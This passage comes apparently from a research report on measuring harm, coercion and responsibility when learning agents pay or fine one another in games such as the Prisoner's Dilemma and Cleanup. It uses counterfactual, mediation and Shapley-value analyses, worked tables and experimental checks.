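A simulation seems to let an experimenter observe both outcomes. A program takes its random numbers from a sequence that depends on a starting number, the seed. An experimenter can train one run with the channel and one without it from the same seed, so that both use the same sequence, and treat them as two versions of one case. Richens and colleagues note that experimenters can measure counterfactuals directly in simulations because they know the random inputs.

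This works well for a single decision, but a training run contains many. After the first incentive changes the recipient's policy, the recipient eventually takes a different action, and the agents reach states that never occur in the other run. A random number that determines whether an apple regrows in one run may determine whether an agent explores in the other. If the early episodes do not determine the outcome of training, runs with the same seed may end up hardly more alike than runs with different seeds.

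Comparing unrelated runs can make harmless incentives look harmful. If baseline runs end at −1 or −2 with equal probability, and the experimenter pairs each with an unrelated baseline run, the second run does worse in a quarter of the pairs. The expected harm is then 0.25, even though no run had incentives. To check for this, the experimenter can retrain the baseline from the same seeds with one extra random draw early on. If the apparent harm between the two sets of baseline runs is as large as that between the incentive and baseline arms, the paired comparison gives no evidence that the incentives harmed anyone.

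Using separate random sequences for the environment and for each agent's exploration keeps the runs comparable for longer, but the result can still depend on how the programmer turns random numbers into events. For example, a random number u between 0 and 1 might decide the recipient's final return. In one program, the recipient gets −1 in both arms when u is below 0.5. In another, it gets −1 when u is below 0.5 without the channel and when u is 0.5 or more with it. Each arm has the same distribution of returns in both programs, but sharing seeds gives an expected harm of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

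Shared seeds still help estimate the mean effect, because any similarity that remains within pairs reduces the noise. An experimenter who uses shared seeds to estimate harm should also report the limits from the separate distributions.

### Counting losers or weighing losses

Some statisticians prefer not to use counterfactual harm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend an "interventionist" definition, under which an option is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard option. By this definition, an incentive is harmful if its welfare effect is negative, which can be estimated from separate runs.

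Their argument uses invented trials of tuberculosis drugs, with six outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who adopts a new drug whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated. A developer who tests each version of an incentive function only against the previous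 one could make the same mistake. Testing every version against the same no-incentive baseline avoids this.

This problem comes from counting the people who lose without measuring how much they lose. Expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, includes the size of each loss. In any one case, the loss from replacing the first option with the third cannot exceed the sum of the losses from the two separate steps. If each step raises average welfare by at least λ times its expected harm, then the direct change from the first option to the third does too. Sawant and Stensrud's example is therefore a good reason not to report the share of recipients harmed on its own, but it doesn't undermine expected harm.

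The *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) defends the interventionist view in another way. Mueller and Pearl gave an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. The rejoinder replies that they used non-experimental data in the counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one, which also detects the harm when it uses the same data. It proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm.

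How much the hidden losses matter depends partly on why some recipients lose and others gain. If the only reason is luck in training, every recipient faces the same odds, and when the two arms have the same distribution of returns, no recipient has a reason in advance to prefer either arm. If the reason is the map, recipients on the open map can expect to lose, and averaging over both maps hides a predictable harm.

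### A default utility instead of a default action

The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) is for deciding whether a particular action harmed someone in a particular case. It uses a default utility, a level of welfare that serves as the standard for that case. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's welfare is below the default utility.
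- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The analyst tests for causation by replacing the action with the alternative, and may hold other facts as they actually were. If a better outcome follows, the action was a cause. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison shows no harm. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. The same reasoning applies when two givers would each have imposed the same fine.

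Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a more serious crash and injures its driver. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him. If the car could have alerted him in time for him to avoid both crashes, it strictly harmed him.

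With the default utility at −2, the fine case counts as harm under both definitions. The definitions give different results when the incentives lower the recipient's utility but leave it above the default. In the runs where the payment replaces mutual cooperation, the recipient's utility falls from −1 to −1.8. This loss of 0.8 is harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, but not under the rival definition, because −1.8 is still above −2.

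Richens and colleagues object to such thresholds, arguing that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Under the rival account, the theft also counts as harm if the default is raised. With a default of −1, there is harm in these runs as well. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They argue that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't.

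They also criticize the use of a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and a standard drug causes a rare and severe reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself, which shows no harm. The comparison also misses the harm of a routine fine when past behaviour is the baseline. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be usual or proper. Comparing the drug with no treatment reveals the harm, as does comparing the fine with no channel.

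The rival definition also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Suppose the default is −1 and the giver could have paid 3 instead of 1.2. The recipient would have received 0 instead of −1.8, so under this definition the smaller payment strictly harmed it, even if it would have received −2 without payment. Richens and colleagues would call this a failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues could reach the same conclusion by setting the default at −2. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default and the range of alternatives.

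Another dispute is over which facts the analyst may hold fixed. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him. On the rival definition, the officer therefore harmed him.

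Richens and colleagues think this is the wrong answer. They let the analyst choose which causal paths to include, depending on the question. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result. But their own account leaves the analyst similar freedom in choosing the default and the list of alternatives.

The rival definition is also harder to apply to a learned incentive function. It requires a search through the alternatives and the sets of facts to hold fixed, which Beckers and colleagues acknowledge is intractable in general. They expect the causal models people use in practice to be small, as the Prisoner's Dilemma is, but a model of a trained network that can send any amount at each of a thousand steps would be large. Estimating limits on expected harm against one baseline requires only the returns from the two arms.

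## Attributing changes in behaviour to the incentives

A payment or fine can change a recipient's welfare directly, by adding to or subtracting from its reward, and indirectly, by leading the agents to play the base game differently. Comparing training runs with and without the incentive channel shows only the combined effect, so the experimenter has to separate the two parts to find out how the incentives produced it. When several agents send or receive incentives, the experimenter also has to work out whose incentives were responsible.

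### Transfers and changes in behaviour

Let E₁ be the recipient's average environment reward when the agents behave as they learned to with the channel, and let E₀ be the average when they behave as they learned to without it. Let T be the average incentive the recipient receives with the channel on, with fines counted as negative. If incentives count fully towards welfare, the recipient gets E₁ + T with the channel and E₀ without it, so

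welfare effect = (E₁ + T) − E₀ = T + (E₁ − E₀).

T is the transfer part, the amount the incentives add or take away while behaviour stays fixed. E₁ − E₀ is the behaviour part, the change in what the recipient earns from the base game because the policies changed. If incentives are weighted by w, the transfer part becomes wT and the behaviour part stays the same.

| | Transfer part | Behaviour part | Welfare effect |
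|---|---|---|---|
| Fine case | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Payment case | +1.2 | −1 | +0.2 |

The behaviour part is the same for the payment and the fine because the recipient makes the same switch, from defecting to cooperating with a defector. The payment compensates the recipient for the switch and the fine does not. Computing the split needs no extra training if the logs from the two arms record environment reward and incentives separately.

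The frozen switch-off measures the transfer part, and an auditor would find the same amount by adding up the penalties in a log. Suppose the giver fines defection by an amount f. If f is below 1, the recipient keeps defecting and loses f every round, all of it in fines. If f is above 1, the recipient cooperates and pays no fines but loses 1 every round. A fine of 1.5 therefore does more harm than a fine of 0.75, even though only the smaller fine leaves penalties in the log.

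### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works partly through something else it changes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin that also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through aspirin. For an incentive function, the channel corresponds to the drug, the agents' behaviour to the aspirin, and the recipient's welfare to the patient's health.

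Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the effect of turning the treatment on while keeping the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without treatment. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the treatment off while changing the intermediate variable to the value it would have had with treatment. In the example with fines, the direct effect is −1.5, because the recipient is still defecting when the fines begin. The indirect effect is −1, because the recipient cooperates even though nobody would fine it for defecting.

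These two effects sum to −2.5, but the fine lowers the recipient's welfare by only 1. For the payment, the two effects are 0 and −1, but the total effect is +0.2. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie that explains why the two effects may not sum to the total. A drug activates a protein, and the drug and protein act on the disease only in combination. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the treatment works. Similarly, a payment for cooperating does nothing for a recipient that always defects.

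Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change means turning the channel off while the agents keep behaving as they learned to with it on. This changes nothing under the fine, but under the payment the recipient loses 1.2. The total effect is therefore −1 − 0 = −1 under the fine and −1 − (−1.2) = +0.2 under the payment. This is the same split into transfers and behaviour, in different notation. In linear models, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

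An experimenter could also change the channel first and the behaviour second. The parts then come out differently:

| | Fine case | Payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer part, at the trained behaviour | 0 | +1.2 |
| Behaviour part, with the channel off | −1 | −1 |
| Transfer part, at the baseline behaviour | −1.5 | 0 |
| Behaviour part, with the channel on | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The first two rows sum to the welfare effect, as do the last two. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls such alternatives "pure" or "total" effects, depending on whether the other variable is held at its untreated or treated value. The two versions of the transfer part differ by 1.5 under the fine and 1.2 under the payment, as do the two versions of the behaviour part. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this difference the mediated interaction. In these cases it equals c −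 d, the difference between the incentives for cooperating and defecting, which is also what makes the recipient switch.

Measuring the behaviour part with the channel off is a better way to attribute harm. With the channel on, the behaviour part becomes the refusal comparison, which makes any incentive that works look beneficial. In the fine case, the whole loss then appears as penalties that a compliant recipient never incurs.

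Pearl notes that experiments on people generally cannot measure natural effects without further assumptions. For example, a researcher cannot know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Trained agents are easier to study because the experimenter can copy the policies from the runs with incentives and play them with the channel off. If the recipient sees incentives as it plays, switching them off may change its actions, but the experimenter can instead subtract the recorded incentives from its total reward.

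In practical terms, the behaviour part of a fine is the loss that the recipient would suffer from a bluff, if it acted as though the fine existed but nobody ever collected it. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a firm wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it had made some decision.

### Comparing policies

The experimenter can check directly how far the incentives changed the recipient's policy. Let π₁ be a recipient's policy from a run with the channel and π₀ one from a run without it. A simple distance between them is

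D = average over observations o of ½ Σₐ |π₁(a | o) − π₀(a | o)|.

The measure is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. The observations should come from both arms, because a policy may behave arbitrarily in situations that did not occur during its training.

Policies differ between seeds even without incentives, so the distance between incentive and baseline runs should be compared with the distance between baseline runs. If 30% of baseline runs end in mutual cooperation and the rest in mutual defection, two randomly chosen baseline recipients differ 42% of the time, which gives an expected distance of 0.42 between two sets of runs without incentives. If recipients always cooperate under the incentives, each differs from 70% of baseline recipients, so the average distance between incentive and baseline runs is 0.7.

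A large distance doesn't imply harm. With the usual baseline of mutual defection, the distance is 1 under both the fine and the payment.

### Scaling the incentives down

If incentives caused a change in a recipient's behaviour, weakening them should eventually reverse that change. The experimenter multiplies every incentive by a factor k, lowers k in steps from 1 to 0, and lets the recipient learn at each step until its behaviour settles. The giver's policy and incentive function should stay frozen, because a giver that kept learning could raise its incentives to make up for the smaller k.

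In the worked cases, the recipient cooperates when k(c − d) exceeds 1, so it should go back to defecting when k falls below 0.67 under the fine and 0.83 under the payment.

| k | Fine: transfer part | Fine: behaviour part | Payment: transfer part | Payment: behaviour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1.2 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1 | +1.08 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
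| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an unfamiliar game, the switching point estimates how much the recipient loses by complying. The estimate is k at that point multiplied by the full gap between the incentives, which is 0.67 × 1.5 under the fine and 0.83 × 1.2 under the payment. Both are about 1, which matches the behaviour part. If the recipient switches at some unrelated point, or never switches, something other than the current incentives is maintaining its behaviour.

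Learning is slow near the threshold. At k = 0.7, the fine exceeds the threshold by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at full strength, so the net incentive to cooperate is a tenth as strong. A recipient that has stopped exploring may not learn that the incentives have changed.

Repeating the test with untrained recipients, this time raising k from 0, helps to detect this inertia. If recipients cooperate at k = 0.5 as k falls but not as it rises, their behaviour depends on past incentives as well as present ones. In the Stag Hunt of Baumann and colleagues, cooperation survived the planner's removal, so lowering k would probably not have changed the recipients' behaviour.

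### A yoked control

A recipient might also change its behaviour because it receives a lot of reward or punishment regardless of what it does. Psychologists who study animal learning separate these explanations with a yoked control. One animal's actions determine when it receives a shock, and a second animal receives the same shocks at the same times, whatever it does.

In a yoked control for learning agents, the experimenter trains one recipient with the live incentive function and records every payment and fine. A second recipient, in a separate copy of the game, receives the same amounts at the same steps, regardless of its own behaviour. The giver follows the same policy in both copies. The placebo channel, by contrast, discards the incentives.

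A recipient that gets the same incentive for cooperating and defecting learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the end of training, the average rewards are:

| | Retrained baseline | Yoked recipient | Recipient with live incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine case | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Payment case | −2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The transfer part is the difference between the baseline and the yoked recipient, which is 0 under the fine and +1.2 under the payment. The behaviour part is the difference between the yoked recipient and the recipient with live incentives, which is −1 in both cases. The control therefore gives the same split experimentally, provided that the unconditional incentives don't change the yoked recipient's behaviour from the baseline.

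When the live and yoked agents behave alike, the change in behaviour probably has a cause other than the conditions attached to the reward. The constant reward in *PIMbot* did not depend on what the robots did, so a yoked robot would have received the same reward as the live one, and its learning would probably have failed in the same way. The experimenter could then attribute the change to the size of the reward rather than to any condition attached to it.

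A yoked recipient's defections can coincide by chance with the live recipient's fines, especially in a short experiment. Yoking several recipients to each live one and averaging their results reduces this problem.

### Influence without regard to welfare

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a widely applicable measure of how much one agent affects another. They used it as an extra reward to encourage coordination. The calculation asks how the second agent's action probabilities would have changed if the first had acted differently:

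influence of k on j = D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) · p(ã | sⱼ) ].

Here aₖ is the action agent k took, ã runs over the actions it could have taken, and sⱼ is what agent j observes. The sum averages j's response over k's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The measure's average over many situations estimates the mutual information between the agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's action helps to predict the other's.

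Suppose the giver sends one of two signals with equal probability, and the recipient always cooperates after one and always defects after the other. The influence is 1 bit. The formula does not include the recipient's rewards, so the influence is the same whether following the signals raises the recipient's reward by 10 or lowers it by 10.

The measure would also miss the incentives in the worked cases if it were applied step by step. The recipient does not see an incentive before it acts, so changing the incentive at one step does not affect its action at that step. To detect the incentives, the experimenter would have to treat the whole incentive function as the giver's action and the recipient's trained policy as the response. If half the training runs have the channel, the influence is then 1 bit under both the fine and the payment, although the fine lowers the recipient's welfare by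 1 and the payment raises it by 0.2.

Jaques and colleagues found that when agents could send each other messages, those more influenced by the messages also tended to earn more reward from the environment. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup, a public-goods game, and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers explain that a listener can ignore messages and learns how to act from environment reward alone, so it should respond only to messages that help it.

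Neither condition holds for an incentive channel like LIO's, so a fine can influence the recipient without giving it any useful information. Jaques and colleagues caution that one agent may be able to influence another's actions non-cooperatively when the influence does not pass through messages.

Averages over time can also hide brief but important influence. In the message experiments, influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10% of steps. An experimenter using the measure to find moments worth examining should look at the peaks, then check what happened to the recipient's reward.

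### Following an effect through other agents

Some later work traces influence through to an outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might help the patient because the treatment is better or because the clinician responds differently.

Comparing three versions of the same case isolates the clinician's part. The first has the original recommendation, and the second has a different one. The third keeps the original recommendation and the AI's original later actions, but the clinician acts as in the second. The difference in outcome between the third version and the first is the effect that passes through the clinician.

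In simulations where the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at alternative recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. For nearly 40% of these, more than 75 points of the increase passed through the clinician. They suggest defining counterfactual harm in the same way, to measure the harm an action causes through a chosen set of agents.

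Working out these effects from records of past play requires further assumptions about how chance enters each decision. In a separate test with a known answer, wrong assumptions could cause substantial errors.

### Several givers

Removing one giver's incentives at a time can fail to show which giver caused a loss. Suppose a second agent, outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, also fines the recipient 1.5 for defecting. Either fine is enough to make the recipient cooperate and lose 1. If the experimenter removes only one, the recipient still cooperates and its welfare doesn't change. The test therefore attributes no harm to either giver, even though the recipient would be 1 better off if both fines were removed.

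The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total effect instead. Imagine adding the givers one at a time in a random order and recording how much the recipient's welfare changes as each arrives. A giver's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of givers that leaves out giver i. There are n givers, |S| is the number of givers in S, and v(S) is the recipient's welfare effect when only the givers in S can send incentives. With two fines that are each sufficient alone, the giver that arrives first contributes −1 and the other contributes 0. Each giver arrives first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of −0.5.

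When the fines are smaller, at 0.75 each, a recipient fined by only one giver still defects, and its welfare falls by 0.75. If both givers fine it, it cooperates and its welfare falls by 1. Removing either giver raises the recipient's welfare by 0.25, so the removal test attributes a total of 0.5 to the two givers, which is only half of the loss. The Shapley values are again −0.5 each.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues return to the sepsis simulation in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024). They find the Shapley value attractive because it is the only method that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an agent that contributes nothing gets zero, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its own contributions and rises with them. In the simulation, the separate effects through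 the clinician and the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up.

Their method divides an effect among the agents that transmit it, which is different from dividing it among the givers that caused it. A similar calculation can show whose change of policy accounts for the behaviour part. Suppose that, without a channel, both agents cooperate and answer any defection with a defection in the next round, so the recipient gets −1. With fines, the giver always defects and the recipient always cooperates, so the recipient gets −3. The experimenter can mix the trained policies with the channel off and measure the recipient's long-run reward:

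| | Recipient answers defection | Recipient always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Giver answers defection | −1 | −1 |
| Giver always defects | −2 | −3 |

The Shapley value attributes 1.5 of the total loss of 2 to the giver's change of policy and 0.5 to the recipient's. These shares do not measure blame. In the original fine case, the giver defects with or without the channel, so the recipient's switch to cooperation accounts for the entire loss, even though the giver's fine caused it.

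The Shapley value can also depend on situations that never arise. Suppose one giver fines defection by 1.5 and another pays 1.2 for cooperation. The recipient loses 1 with the fine alone, and gains 0.2 with the payment alone or with both. Removing the fine while the payment remains would therefore not change the recipient's payoff, but the fine's Shapley value is −0.5 and the payment's is +0.7. An operator deciding whether to remove the fine needs the effect of removing it, which is 0. The −0.5 is more useful for dividing responsibility, because it still counts the fine as harmful when somebody else happens to pay the recipient.

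The main practical obstacle is cost. The experimenter has to train populations for every possible set of givers, and n givers have 2ⁿ sets. With 64 training runs per set, the totals are:

| Givers | Sets to train | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

Sampling random orders reduces the computation but gives an estimate. With ten givers, 20 random orders require at most 182 sets. Givers that always behave alike can also share a single switch.

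The same formula can assign credit to individual actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats each action in an episode as a player and measures how the outcome would have changed if some of the actions had been different. The actions in a 20-action episode can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so a practical method has to estimate the values from samples.

### Several recipients

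One giver can also harm several recipients in a way that no single recipient's incentives reveal. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) describes a developer who wants to buy a green area owned by three neighbours. All three would lose from the sale, which needs only two of their votes to pass.

Suppose each neighbour would lose 10. The developer promises each of them 1 for a yes vote, or 11 if that vote is decisive, meaning that the sale would fail without it. A neighbour then faces these payoffs:

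| The other two vote | Voting no | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −10 + 11 = 1 |
| Both yes | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

Voting yes leaves each neighbour 1 better off than voting no, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer never has to pay the 11. Each neighbour ends up with −9, of which the transfer part is +1 and the behaviour part is −10.

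Suppose the experimenter tests the scheme by removing the offer to one neighbour. The other two still vote yes, so the sale goes ahead and the neighbour without an offer gets −10. The offer appears to have made that neighbour 1 better off, and the same test gives the same result for the other two. But if the experimenter removes all three offers and everyone votes no, each neighbour gets 0, so the scheme as a whole leaves each of them 9 worse off.

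Removing one neighbour's offer as a test also changes what the other two receive. If the neighbour without an offer votes no, the other two votes become decisive and the developer owes each of those neighbours 11, which raises their payoffs from −9 to 1. An experimenter who recorded only the first neighbour's welfare would miss these gains.

Shapley values show more precisely which offers cause the harm. If a neighbour without an offer always votes no, a neighbour's own offer adds 1 to that neighbour's welfare regardless of the order in which offers are added, and the offers to the other two subtract 5 each, for a total of −9.

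Runs without incentives could also end in approval. A unanimous yes vote is an equilibrium even without bribes, because one neighbour who switched to no would not stop the sale. Voting no is safer, and simple learners that start from even odds would move towards it. But if a share r of baseline runs did end in approval, the average effect on each neighbour would be −9 + 10r, which is less harmful than the −9 obtained by assuming a unanimous no.

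Dal Bó shows that the developer can reduce the promised 1 to almost nothing. The 2007 journal article extends the result to committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive when the sale passes, so the developer has to pay everyone. Talking beforehand protects the neighbours only if they can make binding agreements, because otherwise each still does better by voting yes.

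The scheme is an example of what economists call contracts with externalities, in which one person's agreement affects others. Dal Bó says that Segal (1999) treats the general case and that both papers use "divide and rule" offers, which make one agent's payoff depend on what the others do. Genicot and Ray (2006) study a related problem in which the alternatives for agents who haven't signed get worse as more of the others sign.

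A learned incentive function could discover such a scheme. LIO's incentive function takes in the actions of all the other agents, so it can reward a decisive action differently from an ordinary one if its maximum incentive is high enough. To test for this, the experimenter can retrain the giver with an incentive function whose only input is the action of the agent it rewards. In Dal Bó's model, this restriction raises the developer's cost from almost nothing to about 20, because the developer must then fully compensate two neighbours for their losses, while the third still loses 10 and gets no payment.

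## Telling coercion from bargains, extortion and useful punishment

To identify coercion, the experimenter has to check separately whether the giver controlled the recipient by threats. Neither the welfare effect nor its division into transfers and behaviour shows this, because a threat can leave its target better off and an offer can leave its recipient worse off.

### Threats that help and offers that hurt

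Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can send incentives, and each fines the other 1.5 for defecting. Their total rewards are then:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, −1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.5, −3 | −3.5, −3.5 |

Cooperating earns each agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore learn to cooperate and get −1, instead of the −2 they would get without incentives. Each agent faces the same fine and the same pressure of 0.5 as the recipient in the fine case, but the welfare effect is +1 instead of −1 because the other agent has to cooperate too.

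Comparing refusal with the baseline would miss both threats. An agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 0 minus the fine, or −1.5, which is better than the baseline payoff of −2. The experimenter can detect the threat only by holding the other agent's move fixed and comparing the payoff from defecting with the fine (−1.5) to the payoff from defecting without it (0).

Losses can also occur without a threat. The payment of 1.2 costs the recipient 0.8 in any run that would otherwise have reached mutual cooperation. All four combinations are possible:

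| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Giver threatens | Each agent fines the other for defecting (+1) | Fine case (−1) |
| Giver does not threaten | Payment case (+0.2) | Payment replaces mutual cooperation (−0.8) |

The mutual fines can count as coercive even though both agents gain from them, because the agents never agreed to them and either one would earn more by defecting if the other stopped fining it. If they had agreed to the fines in advance, the word would hardly fit. Reporting the threat and the welfare effect separately lets readers judge the combination for themselves.

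### Different incentives, identical behaviour

Paying the recipient 1.5 for cooperating has the same effect on its behaviour as fining it 1.5 for defecting. Both make the gap c − d equal to 1.5, and only that gap affects what the recipient learns. Mixtures of the two work equally well:

| Payment for cooperating | Fine for defecting | Total reward if it cooperates | Total reward if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
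| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −2.75 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −3 | −3.5 |

In every row, the giver defects, the recipient learns to cooperate, and the recipient's environment reward is −3. But if incentives count towards the recipient's welfare, it ends up with −1.5 under the pure payment and −3 under the pure fine.

The reason is general. If a giver adds the same amount k to the incentive for every action, the recipient's expected update doesn't change, because

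Σₐ π(a | o) · k · ∇ log π(a | o) = 0.

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so reinforcing every action equally favours none of them, although a large k makes individual updates noisier. If a giver replaced its payments with fines of the same size, an observer who recorded only the agents' moves would notice no difference.

The equivalence no longer holds if the recipient can end the episode early or decline the incentives. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives. An agent with that choice would accept the payments and reject the fines.

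An experimenter can test something similar by freezing the giver and letting the recipient leave the game with the baseline payoff of −2. The recipient would stay in the first two rows of the table and leave in the last two. This test detects a loss relative to the baseline, but it doesn't detect every threat, since the recipient would stay in the second row even though it includes a fine.

The two middle rows combine an offer with a threat. Philosophers call this a "throffer", a word Hillel Steiner coined in the 1970s. On his account, complying with a throffer is better than the normal course of events and refusing it is worse, whereas with a threat both are worse. He also held that the force of any proposal depends only on how much better it is to comply than to refuse, which for a learning agent depends on the gap c − d.

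Robert Stevens objected with the example of someone who demands a cow in exchange for a handful of beans and threatens to kill the owner for refusing. This proposal combines an offer and a threat, even though the owner would rather have kept the cow. Stevens instead asks whether a proposal makes complying more attractive than it was before, and refusing less attractive.

If −2 is the normal outcome, the payment of 1.2 with a fine of 0.3 is a throffer by both tests. The even mixture is a throffer by Stevens's test but a threat by Steiner's, because even a recipient that complies ends up below −2. Stevens's test suits an incentive function better because it needs only the signs of c and d. It also detects the threats in the mutual fines. But it can miss a threat to withdraw something the recipient already had. If a giver has always paid the recipient 1.5 regardless of its behaviour, stopping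 the payment after a defection works like a fine, although no incentive is negative.

### Probing the giver with scripted recipients

An experimenter can't tell from behaviour whether the giver is rewarding compliance or threatening to punish refusal, and the log of a compliant recipient contains no penalties. The experimenter therefore has to examine the incentive function directly by freezing the giver, replacing the recipient with a scripted program, and recording the incentives the program receives.

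At least three scripts are useful: one that complies, one that refuses, and one that tries to comply but fails. The failed attempts show whether the giver responds to effort or only to results, which matters because a recipient may be unable to avoid a fine for failure. The main patterns are:

| Complies | Tries but fails | Refuses | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing | Nothing | Offer that rewards results |
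| Payment | Payment | Nothing | Offer that rewards effort |
| Nothing | Nothing | Fine | Threat the recipient can avoid by trying |
| Nothing | Fine | Fine | Threat the recipient can avoid only by succeeding |
| Payment | Payment | Payment | Unconditional gift, as in *PIMbot* |
| Fine | Fine | Fine | Unconditional fine, which puts no pressure on the recipient |

When the incentive function is separate, as in LIO, the experimenter can test it without new play by taking observations from the log, substituting an action the recipient didn't take, and reading the output. Scripted play is still worthwhile, because a recipient that refuses for many steps can lead the game into situations the log does not contain. When punishing is one of the giver's ordinary actions, as in the penalty game of Schmid and colleagues, the expected fine is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size.

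Yang and colleagues trained two LIO agents in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One agent came to specialize in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. At intervals during training, the researchers tested this harvester with three scripted agents and averaged the incentives it gave over 20 episodes. One scripted agent cleaned successfully, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around in the river without cleaning.

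After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 training episodes, the harvester gave significantly more to the agent that cleaned than to the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues think the incentive function probably stopped distinguishing success from failure because the harvester's real partner had already learned to clean successfully.

In LIO, the incentive for refusing can drift once the recipient almost always complies. Suppose the recipient has a standard softmax policy and complies with probability θ. The effect of this incentive on the recipient's expected update is then proportional to θ(1 − θ), which approaches zero as θ approaches 1. The incentive's expected cost also approaches zero. Training then does little to correct the incentive, which can change as the network is adjusted for other situations. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues found that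 the incentives stayed correct when the agents explored enough to still take uncooperative actions occasionally.

A fine could drift in the same way. It might shrink to nothing after the recipient has learned to comply, and the recipient would still obey a threat that no longer exists. Or the final network might output a large fine for an action the recipient never tried, and that fine could not have affected what the recipient learned. The experimenter should therefore test copies of the giver saved while the recipient's behaviour was changing, as well as the final copy.

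### Extortion through ordinary moves

A giver can also pressure a recipient through its own moves in the base game, which examining the incentive function would not detect. The best-known example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Press and Dyson proved in 2012 that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some of the strategies they found use this power for extortion.

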